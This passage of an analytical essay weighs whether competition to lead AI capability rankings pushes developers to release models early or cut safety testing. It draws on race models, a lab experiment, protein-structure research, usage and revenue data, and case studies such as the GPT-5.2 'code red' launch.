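The cancellation assumes that the competitor will launch whatever happens and that one company's caution doesn't reduce the danger. Tan also assumes that the second company gets roughly nothing, which may be true of a race to artificial general intelligence but not of a race for the top of a ranking. Most of the harm that developers test for today, such as leaked customer data, hurts the company responsible much more than its competitors, so that harm stays in the calculation.

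In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can react to each other as they advance a technology, which raises their profits and the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. Each firm wants to continue as long as a further step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. Past some point, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by that point. If the firms are slow to learn of a stop, racing until disaster can become self-reinforcing.

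Learning sooner that a competitor has stopped doesn't always help, though. A firm is then tempted to stop second, because it can keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When the firms are moderately unsure whether their competitor is rational, initial improvements in monitoring can destroy an agreement to stop early, and only very fast detection restores it.

AI companies can see each other's releases but not the models they use internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a related model, includes the delay between having a capability and showing it. It finds that a longer delay makes breaking a joint slowdown more tempting, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its competitor can respond. If every developer spent an extra three months safety-testing finished models, each would also have three more months to build a lead unseen.

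Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, over a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months when they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

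The labs race because they compete to arrive first and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Ending the competition would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, even if the labs still ignored the danger to one another. Competition accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first, and its share averages 65% across the two orders. For these figures, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, the average share falls to 44%.

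Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest at the level that makes them choose this, rather than measuring how strongly labs respond to it. At that speed, an extra month of delay would lower the cumulative risk by 8.3%. The other incentives to hurry justify giving up a reduction of only 0.75%, so the model attributes the rest to the contest. If labs race for some other reason, such as overconfidence, the estimated strength of the contest includes that effect too.

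In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the additional labs don't change the industry's total danger at a given level of effort. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. These results concern the pace of research over years, and offer little direct evidence on whether a developer should hold a finished model for another month. They do support the idea that the prize for being first matters more than how quickly another lab would claim it.

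### Experimental evidence

People in a race may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe and moved one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. The more often players chose Unsafe, the greater their risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

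The researchers expected people to be more careful when the risk was higher, but found no difference between the groups facing 60% and 90% risk. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were almost twice as high after their opponent had chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, although this effect was weaker and only just reached statistical significance in one of the main analyses.

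The two researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The players were also volunteers in a short game, whereas a company has legal advice and a reputation to protect. But if executives behave similarly, frequent changes of leader could encourage risk-taking even when waiting has the higher expected payoff, because most developers in such a market are behind most of the time.

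### Evidence from structural biology

The best real-world evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish each protein's three-dimensional shape. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competition in *Race to the Bottom*. A scientist with promising data can get a better result by spending longer on it, but somebody else may publish in the meantime. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists rush more when the reward for first place is much larger than the reward for second, when a competitor is likely to exist, and when competitors tend to start at about the same time.

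Biologists deposit these structures in a public database that scores them on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. This let Hill and Stein compare over 20,000 projects. They used facts available beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure, and treated that prediction as a measure of the project's promise. Highly promising projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than unpromising ones. Scientists also finished the highly promising projects over two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

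Competition seems to have caused the drop in quality on promising proteins. Hill and Stein checked whether these proteins were just harder to work on by looking at government-funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who cared less about publishing first. The drop was smaller for these groups, but if difficulty explained it, their work should have suffered equally.

They also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a competitor was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told to expect competition said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks was only 3.4% lower, though the reduction was larger for repeating key experiments and running new ones. A survey of over 8,000 researchers in other sciences found much the same pattern.

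How far this carries over to AI depends on two conditions that Hill and Stein give for competition to lower quality in a field. Losing has to carry a real penalty, and less time has to mean worse work. Safety evaluation meets the second condition when a developer skips tests, but not when it automates them. The penalty for losing need not be huge, since scientists rushed even though theirs was modest. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that the losers of these races still got much of the credit and were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

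Protein research differs from AI releases in important ways. A protein's structure can be discovered only once, while AI developers get a new chance to lead a ranking every few weeks. The quality scores measure how well a structure fits the data, which is closer to an AI model's reliability than to its safety. The scientists were also cutting months from projects that took over a year, so we can't tell from the results what a company would do with a testing period of a few weeks.

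Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality, but the first improved version took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Improving a protein structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Hill and Stein contrast this with a biologist's survey of egg proteins from over 700 species of birds. If he had published early with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating anything.

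Engineers can fix some faults in AI models, such as a rude tone or a broken feature, within days, so a developer loses little by launching before it has found them all. Faults that come from the main training run are harder to fix, since correcting them can mean training the model again. And if somebody uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, releasing a better version the next month will not undo the harm.

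## What is first place worth in users and revenue?

Whether AI developers lose more by waiting to release a model when leads are short depends on how much of the value of first place is a daily gain, v, and how much is a one-time gain, P, that outlasts the lead. Company accounts don't show either figure, but economists have studied which models customers use. The split between v and P seems to differ among software developers who pay per request, companies that sign contracts, and consumers who use a chat app.

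### Software developers

Software developers usually access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send text to the model and receive an answer. Switching models can be as simple as editing one setting, particularly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single API. The remaining work is mostly testing, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another.

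*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines whether customers rush to the best model and leave as soon as a better one appears, as one might expect when switching is this easy. It uses daily OpenRouter data on 249 models from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and compares usage before and after the launches of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Customers adopted the new models quickly, and usage settled within a few weeks of each launch, but they mostly didn't abandon competitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious drop at OpenAI or DeepSeek. The two Gemini launches caused no obvious drop in usage of any other model, so they seem to have increased total usage. Popular apps also used several models at once.

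Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to a test of what first place is worth, because it took the lead on the ECI on March 25 and still held it when Fradkin's data end. Its usage rose fast but stayed below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more even though it never led the ECI and cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without its reasoning mode, it also scored lower on a coding benchmark, at 60.4% against 72.9%. The test is imperfect because OpenRouter at first offered only a free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with tight usage limits.

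The Claude result affects estimates of how much revenue a developer loses by delaying a release. A customer who switches from a developer's old model to its new one at the same price adds revenue only if they use it more. If Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a month, many of its eventual users would presumably have kept paying for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic would have lost much less revenue than the new model's sales figures suggest, as long as no competitor won those customers in the meantime.

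*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and adds records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It finds that the most-used model typically keeps its position for only a few months. The ten leading models of December 2025 had no OpenRouter usage in February because they had not come out yet. They had about 30% of usage in September and about 60% in December.

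Companies' shares moved almost as much. Anthropic's peaked at 50% early in the year and Google's at just over 40% around midyear. In late August xAI took a large share from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that never led the ECI. OpenAI led the ECI for about ten months of 2025, yet it isn't one of the three companies that Demirer and colleagues say have had the largest share. OpenRouter understates OpenAI's sales because many of its customers buy from it directly or through Azure, but usage on OpenRouter still clearly didn't follow the ranking.

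One reason is that most work doesn't need the best model. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, but about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored around 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Programmers were among the quickest to upgrade, and their favourite model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. People who used models for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the latest version of their favourite.

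Demirer and colleagues also compared prices across 152 models. Each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best models then scored above 70, was associated with a price about 3% to 5% higher, depending on the controls used. So a one-point lead would justify only a slightly higher price. They did not test whether the top model can also charge a premium for being first, and that premium could be larger.

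### Do early customers stay?

The best evidence for a one-time gain comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It grouped users by the month they started using a model and counted how many were still active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who started on Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started on Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of each group were still using the model in the fifth month. People who started using these two models later were much less likely to stay.

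The researchers call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. Customers try each new model on jobs that no existing model can do well. When a model works, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch, even after competitors catch up. A developer therefore has only a short time to win these customers, and a short lead puts that gain at risk. This is close to the argument for releasing quickly.

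A model can gain a lot of usage at launch without keeping its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon had more usage than any model Fradkin compared it with, but the OpenRouter researchers found no group of its users that stayed, and by December 2025 its share was negligible. Some users of DeepSeek's models, by contrast, left for a month or two, apparently to try alternatives, and then came back.

The customers who stayed had not chosen the model in first place. OpenAI's o3 led the ECI when Claude 4 Sonnet's loyal users arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place in April, about two months before its loyal users joined. The most extreme case in the study is GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model whose first users, in July 2024, stayed while all later groups left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI that month. So the lasting gain seems to go to the first model that does a particular job at an acceptable price.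 A developer that waits can still lose that gain to a competitor, but the half-life of a first-place lead is a poor estimate of how soon.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that people who try a model in its first weeks are professionals with a real project, who might have stayed with whatever model they chose. *State of AI* doesn't separate this from the effect of being first. It also can't distinguish a customer who stopped using Claude from one who started buying it directly from Anthropic.

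If we take the 40% remaining after five months at face value and assume the same fraction leaves each month, about 17% of loyal customers leave every month, half have gone after 3.8 months, and the average customer stays for about five and a half months. That is well beyond the seven weeks for which a typical model leads. The gain is still modest, at less than half a year's spending per customer, and the estimate is based on the best groups in the study. It is too low if the customers who remain become less likely to leave, as often happens.

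OpenRouter is also a very small part of the market. Its customers were spending just over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, put companies' total spending on model APIs at $8.4 billion by mid-2025, so OpenRouter handled less than 1% of it. Its users are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, who probably switch models more readily than most customers.

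### Companies with contracts

Before a large company can change models, its lawyers have to agree terms, its security staff have to check where the data goes, and its engineers have to test every system that depends on the model. This work makes a company unlikely to switch suppliers over a competitor's three-week lead in a ranking, but it also means that a developer that does win the company as a customer can expect to keep it for longer than three weeks.

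The Azure records show how such customers used models through June 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% in two years, but most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage on one model. They seem to have been trying out alternatives rather than splitting their work among several models.

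This concentration may not reflect loyalty, because a firm that gives one model 90% of its work can give a different model 90% the next quarter. Among well-known models, Azure also sold mostly OpenAI's and did not yet offer Anthropic's, so the records can't show whether a firm using OpenAI through Azure also used Anthropic through another cloud company.

Companies have been trying to stay free to switch AI suppliers, as Axios reported, and falling prices give them another reason to. Martindale (2026) argues in *The price of AI is crashing* that loyalty to one supplier has limited appeal when prices can fall so fast. Companies can also change models while keeping a long contract with a cloud provider, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell models from more than one developer.

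About a third of the money firms expected to spend on AI in 2026 was an increase over 2025. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The 2026 figure comes to roughly $280 billion across private employers, though it covers all AI spending and not just access to models. Developers can each win some of the new spending without persuading anyone to switch from a competitor, which is one reason a company's sales can grow while it falls in the rankings.

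### Consumers and the Gemini 3 episode

People who use a chat app have the least reason to switch when the rankings change. They face no technical barrier to switching, but their current app is already on their phone and holds their past conversations. Any recent model can also handle many of their questions, so they may not notice a difference when a new model leads the ECI.

Google held first place on the ECI for 23 days in late 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned staff to expect "rough vibes", according to EMARKETER's *Gemini 3 challenges OpenAI as ChatGPT traffic to publishers drops*. Altman also declared a "code red" inside the company.

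That December, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared" (Keegan, *Altman*). OpenAI hoped to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

Altman gave no numbers and had an obvious reason to sound calm, since the interview was about Disney's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. We don't know how bad an impact he had feared. His statement is still some evidence against first place bringing a large daily gain among consumers, because a sudden loss of users would have been hard to deny when outside firms estimate the traffic of every large app.

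Three weeks may be too short to change people's habits, however. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported app-tracker data showing that by February 2026 ChatGPT was losing app and web share to Gemini and other competitors. Its number of users was still growing as its share fell, according to Muppidi in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*.

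Gemini kept gaining share after Google had lost first place. Gemini 3's brief lead may have caused this lasting gain by attracting people who tried the app and stayed. But Google can also promote Gemini through its search engine and phones, whoever leads the rankings. We can't separate these two effects using the share figures, so we can learn little from the episode about the size of P for consumers.

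### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 provides a second test. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target (described in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Annualized revenue is revenue from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly how it calculates its figure.

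An apparent drop in OpenAI's revenue run rate earlier in the autumn had a different cause. Several news outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion in September, but OpenAI told investors in October that it was $20 billion lower (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026).

*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the difference between the two figures to how they count sales through cloud companies, not to lost sales. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

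If both $50 billion figures use OpenAI's usual method, the restatement therefore can't explain the flat revenue. It does mean that comparing OpenAI's published revenue with Anthropic's makes OpenAI look smaller than it is.

OpenAI's growth rates fit badly with the idea that revenue follows the ranking. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. Yet Anthropic's Fable 5 led the ECI for about nine of the third quarter's 13 weeks. OpenAI also says that its annualized revenue from businesses, Anthropic's strongest market, doubled that quarter. GPT-6 Astra then took first place on the ECI in September, and within about a month OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Sales may respond to a release after a delay, so this doesn't prove that first place is worthless.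 But if first place added a lot of revenue each day, the gain should have been visible in the following two months.

The report's anonymous sources partly blame the end of the growth on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's next model. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised the way it operated a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra was in the top two on the ECI at the time, so a high score didn't guarantee that customers would like it. The model also seems to have been on sale for only part of the two months, so its reception probably can't be the whole explanation.

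Landymore adds that existing customers had not increased their spending. Forlini points to strong competition from Anthropic for business customers and to Google's Neon model, which was gaining share on OpenRouter. Neon came out in late November, too late to have affected the figures much.

OpenAI had also cancelled a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which left its customers with fewer new products to buy. This may well have reduced sales, but neither Forlini nor Landymore lists the cancellation among the causes, and no published figure separates its effect from those of the other causes. The blame placed on GPT-6.2 suggests that releasing a model customers dislike can also hurt growth.

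Revenue of $50 billion a year is about $137 million a day, so the daily gain of $1 million in the worked examples above would be less than 1% of OpenAI's sales. If $50 billion is 20% below target, the target was about $62.5 billion and OpenAI was missing about $34 million a day. That amount includes every cause of the shortfall, and OpenAI would still have had to pay for computing power out of it. Even if a missing or disappointing model accounted for only a tenth of the shortfall, OpenAI would have lost over $3 million a day in revenue. For a company this large, a small percentage change in revenue can be worth a lot of testing time.

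### Investors, recruits and the press

First place might also help a developer raise money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. If losing first place just before such a sale lowered the share price by 1%, the company would have to issue about 1% more shares to raise the same amount. This would cost its existing owners around $800 million, which is 16 times the one-time gain assumed in the worked examples.

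Nobody has shown that ranking first helps a developer raise money. If it does, the gain would come only once, at the time of the fundraising, so a developer about to raise money would have an unusually strong reason to release a model beforehand and little extra reason afterward.

Investors seem to pay more attention to revenue than to rankings. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported that AI shares fell in October when OpenAI's lower revenue figure came out. They fell again in December after the report of flat sales, when CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost 12% in a day. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, but its chief executive had just faced a difficult Senate hearing. OpenAI had one of the top two models on the ECI at the time, yet it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round despite lowering the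 amount and valuation it was asking for. A year earlier, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI around the end of the three weeks in which Google led.

There is even less evidence on recruiting. Researchers may prefer to work for the company with the best model, but they also care about pay, computing power and colleagues. Someone who plans to stay for several years has little reason to choose an employer by a ranking that will probably change before they start. A long record of strong models should matter more, and delaying a release by a few weeks does little to damage that record.

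Press attention is easier to see, because new leaders reliably make the news. The coverage probably brings in some customers who would otherwise never have tried the model. But a launch delayed by a month still attracts coverage, so a developer loses this benefit mainly when a competitor takes the lead first.

### Falling prices

A finished model can lose value even if nobody overtakes it, because other companies learn to offer the same performance for less. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games over about three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For instance, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and $0.0004 a question with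 the company's GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later.

The price of a given score falls by 66% a quarter soon after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level may be able to charge a premium until competitors arrive. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors subsidise AI companies' losses, so the measured fall may exaggerate how much cheaper the technology has become. The subsidised price is still the relevant one for a developer that wants to know what it can charge.

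These prices are for a fixed level of performance, and the prices of individual models behave differently. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who keep their models private mostly leave the launch price unchanged, and often charge about the same for the next version. Du (2026) estimated in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with no clear trend for flagship models. So a developer with an ageing flagship usually doesn't have to cut its price, but it loses revenue when customers switch to a cheaper model that is just as good, often the developer's own newer one.

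How much a developer loses by waiting depends on when the market price starts to fall. The estimates here assume that competitors will reach the same performance on the same dates whatever the developer does, and that the model's earnings fall in line with the market price. At the early rate of 66% a quarter, earnings shrink by about 1.2% a day, and a 30-day wait loses about 30% of the model's total earnings. At the average rate of 47% a quarter, it loses 19%. These losses are about as large as the 21% loss from a 30-day wait when the first-place title has a half-life of 90 days, and they apply even to a model that never reaches first place.

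But some of the fall can't begin until the model is public. Competitors can use a released model's answers to train a smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation, and they can see from a launch which new abilities customers will pay for. To that extent, a developer that waits a month also delays its imitators by a month, so its sales come later but aren't much smaller. The developer's own costs also fall over time, so its profit shrinks more slowly than the price.

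Every model eventually loses most of its commercial value. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best freely available models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. If a competitor has already reached the same level, delaying a release by three months uses up at least a quarter of the time before customers can run an equivalent model on their own machines.

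## Have rivals' launches made developers ship early or test less?

Executives who think a few weeks in first place matter will hurry to release models, even though such a short lead may bring little benefit. The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 23 days after Google took first place on the ECI with Gemini 3 Pro.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo on December 1. He wanted more resources for ChatGPT and postponed other work, including plans for advertising, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Teams also had to pause work on Sora, a video app, according to *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* (Keegan), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

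OpenAI's release dates look hurried. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5 came out on August 7 and GPT-5.1 on November 12, 97 days later. GPT-5.2 followed after 29 days. Tom Warren, a reporter at The Verge, wrote in early December that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later that month but had moved it up to December 9 because of competition. It came out on December 11, so even if the original date was December 31, OpenAI released it at most 20 days early.

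*When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025) relays reports that some employees wanted more time and that management overruled them. This is weak evidence because it is secondhand. It is also unclear what the employees wanted the time for, since a model can need "more time in the oven" either to finish safety tests or to improve at ordinary tasks such as making spreadsheets.

OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer and business products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Simo described many months of work on the model. Other executives said that customers such as Notion and Zoom had been testing it for "several weeks", which would mean a working version existed before the code red.

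The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can work on a model for months and still launch it two weeks early. In his memo, Altman had already promised staff a new reasoning model for the following week, so the code red can't have set the date. But Gemini 3 had been out for 13 days when he sent the memo, long enough for OpenAI to have changed its plans.

OpenAI is much less likely to have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge runs to August 31, 2025, 11 months later than GPT-5.1's and 11 weeks before Gemini 3 appeared. Google's launch most likely led OpenAI to release a nearly finished model a week or two early.

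OpenAI's executives deny that they rushed GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. But the executives would have found it awkward to admit rushing. The company already faced several lawsuits over suicides, and on the day of the launch a new one alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide.

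The phrase "code red" proves little by itself. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several before, each time to focus staff on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

In the earlier worked example, the remaining expected harm halves every 14 days, so launching two weeks early doubles it. This applies to OpenAI only if it would have spent the lost two weeks on testing, and it may have meant to spend them polishing the product. From the early launch, OpenAI gained first place on the ECI, by a margin too small to measure, and a tie with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on the Artificial Analysis index.

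Google had been in OpenAI's position three years earlier. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google declared a code red of its own. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months after ChatGPT, but it "still had a lot of issues". Goldman recounts the embarrassments that followed, including inaccurate images from Gemini and a search feature that produced advice to eat glue. These failures are hard to blame on haste, because the first Gemini model didn't appear until December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT.

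### How often new models appear

Some launches will follow a competitor's closely even if nobody is reacting to anybody, because there are now so many of them. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, lists 67 major releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. If launches happen at random with an average gap of g days, the chance that another one falls on the same day, the day before or the day after is

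1 − e^(−3/g)

| Period | Major releases | Average gap | Chance of another launch within a day either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from March) | 8 | 38 days | 8% |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 10% |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 19% |
| 2026 (to mid-July) | 23 | 8 days | 31% |

The true figure for 2026 is probably a little higher. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but according to 21st Century Business Herald's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026), Meta launched the first of its Muse Spark models in April 2026.

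Part of the speed-up comes from new companies releasing models, but individual developers have also sped up. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto attributes some of this to companies shipping smaller updates as they go, instead of saving their improvements for one big annual model. A company can make that switch only once, and it doesn't mean that each new model gets proportionally less care.

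Segreto also claims that any developer that slows down will lose its API revenue to competitors within a quarter. The OpenRouter data fit this claim poorly, since most customers there started using new models without dropping the ones they already used.

The 31% needs two corrections, which roughly cancel out. It includes a company's own launches, but only competitors' launches should count. Excluding its own lowers the chance to about a quarter for OpenAI or Anthropic. But companies launch mostly on working days, and concentrating launches on those days raises the chance for a midweek launch to about a third. At 45 launches a year, around 15 would fall within a day of a competitor's launch by luck alone.

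### Launches that fell together

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Codex. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, puts OpenAI's launch only minutes after Anthropic's, and Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) likewise describes the two as minutes apart. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* goes further and describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to match Anthropic's. (It also gives the day as Wednesday, when February 5 was a Thursday, so it may not be the most careful source.)

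Luck is a poor explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic launching models minutes apart. OpenAI launches a model about once every 35 days, which is about 4% of working days. If both companies announce at random times within the same four hours of the day, the chance that a given Anthropic launch has an OpenAI launch within 15 minutes is about 1 in 200. Over nine Anthropic launches, the chance of this happening at least once is about 4%.

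Besides reaction and luck, a shared deadline could explain the timing. Both companies had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl on Sunday, February 8, and OpenAI's promoted its Codex app. Each had a good reason to release a new coding model that week, whatever the other did. The deadline explains quite well why the launches fell in the same week, but it doesn't explain why they came minutes apart.

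Even if OpenAI timed its launch to match its rival's, it could not have finished, tested and documented GPT-5.3 Codex in a few minutes, so the model must already have been ready. In a launch like this, one company may even have held a finished model for a few days until the other released its own. Near-simultaneous launches are therefore good evidence that companies care about headlines, but not that they cut testing.

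The September cluster is easier to explain by chance. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in the United States on September 3. The 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, dates that release to September 4. If launches average one every eight days, three should fall within 48 hours about once a year. Google and Meta were also releasing models especially often. Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks, and Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's fourth Spark model in five months.

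The newspaper reports that the fastest overtaking that week took five hours. Meta's model scored 62 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, passing Google's, which scored 59. Both trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which led with 66. Only Meta's partners could use the version that scored 62, and the version on public sale scored 61. Meta can't have built either version in five hours, so Google's launch can at most have affected when Meta released them.

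Anthropic and OpenAI shared a launch day again on September 22, when both announced stronger and cheaper models. Campbell (2026) remarked under the headline of *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that companies were supposed to be slowing down. At its usual pace, Anthropic would have launched about nine models between January and that day, each with a 4% chance of sharing a date with OpenAI. The probability of two or more shared dates by chance is then about 5%. This is some evidence that one company was reacting to the other, but the figure overstates it because the calculation was prompted by the two shared dates that made the news.

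When two launches are days apart, the timing is even weaker evidence that one developer was reacting to the other. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 arrived on April 23, one week after Anthropic's latest model. But Anthropic launches so often that a randomly chosen day has about a 21% chance of falling within a week of its last launch.

A better test would take the full list of launch dates, shift all of OpenAI's by the same whole number of weeks, and count how many then coincide with Anthropic's. Repeating this with many different shifts would show how many matches to expect by chance, while preserving the weekdays each company favors and the spacing between its launches. If the real dates matched far more often than the shifted ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

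The number of launches before and after each match would also help show whether companies rush models out or hold them back. If they rush after a competitor's launch, there should be extra launches in the following days and fewer than usual a few weeks later, when those models would otherwise have come out. If they hold finished models back to draw attention away from a competitor's launch, there should be fewer than usual just before it.

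The best evidence would be launch plans written before the competitor launched, such as internal calendars or dates that companies gave journalists and customers in confidence. Of the cases here, only GPT-5.2 has anything like this, in Warren's report of an earlier plan. Plans can also change for reasons unrelated to competitors. The Information reported that in 2026 Altman told staff OpenAI would first give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.

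### Has testing become shorter?

Two newspaper reports made OpenAI's testing time a public issue. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its newest models from months to days. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

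OpenAI already held first place on the ECI with GPT-4 Turbo when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, so it had no lead to regain. It may still have wanted to announce the model before Google's annual conference for software developers, which began the next day. The 2025 report better fits the usual argument that developers rush to regain the lead, because OpenAI's o3 came out a few days after the report and ended a Google lead of just over three weeks.

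Automation can partly make up for shorter testing periods. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes the company relying more on automated evaluations to keep up with faster product development, while keeping some human-led testing. The stopping rule from earlier shows that fewer days of testing need not mean more danger. With a 49-day half-life, the developer in the example tests for about 36 days and launches with about $34 million of expected harm remaining. If automation makes testing twice as fast, so that the remaining harm halves every 7 days instead of every 14, the best testing period falls to about 25 days and the remaining harm to about $17 million.

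This works only for faults that automated tests can find. A script can send a model ten thousand known dangerous requests overnight. It is less help with dangers nobody has thought of, which experts tend to find by using a model for weeks and following up whatever looks odd. A developer that replaces this expert work with automated tests may know less about its model's dangers, even though it will have more test results.

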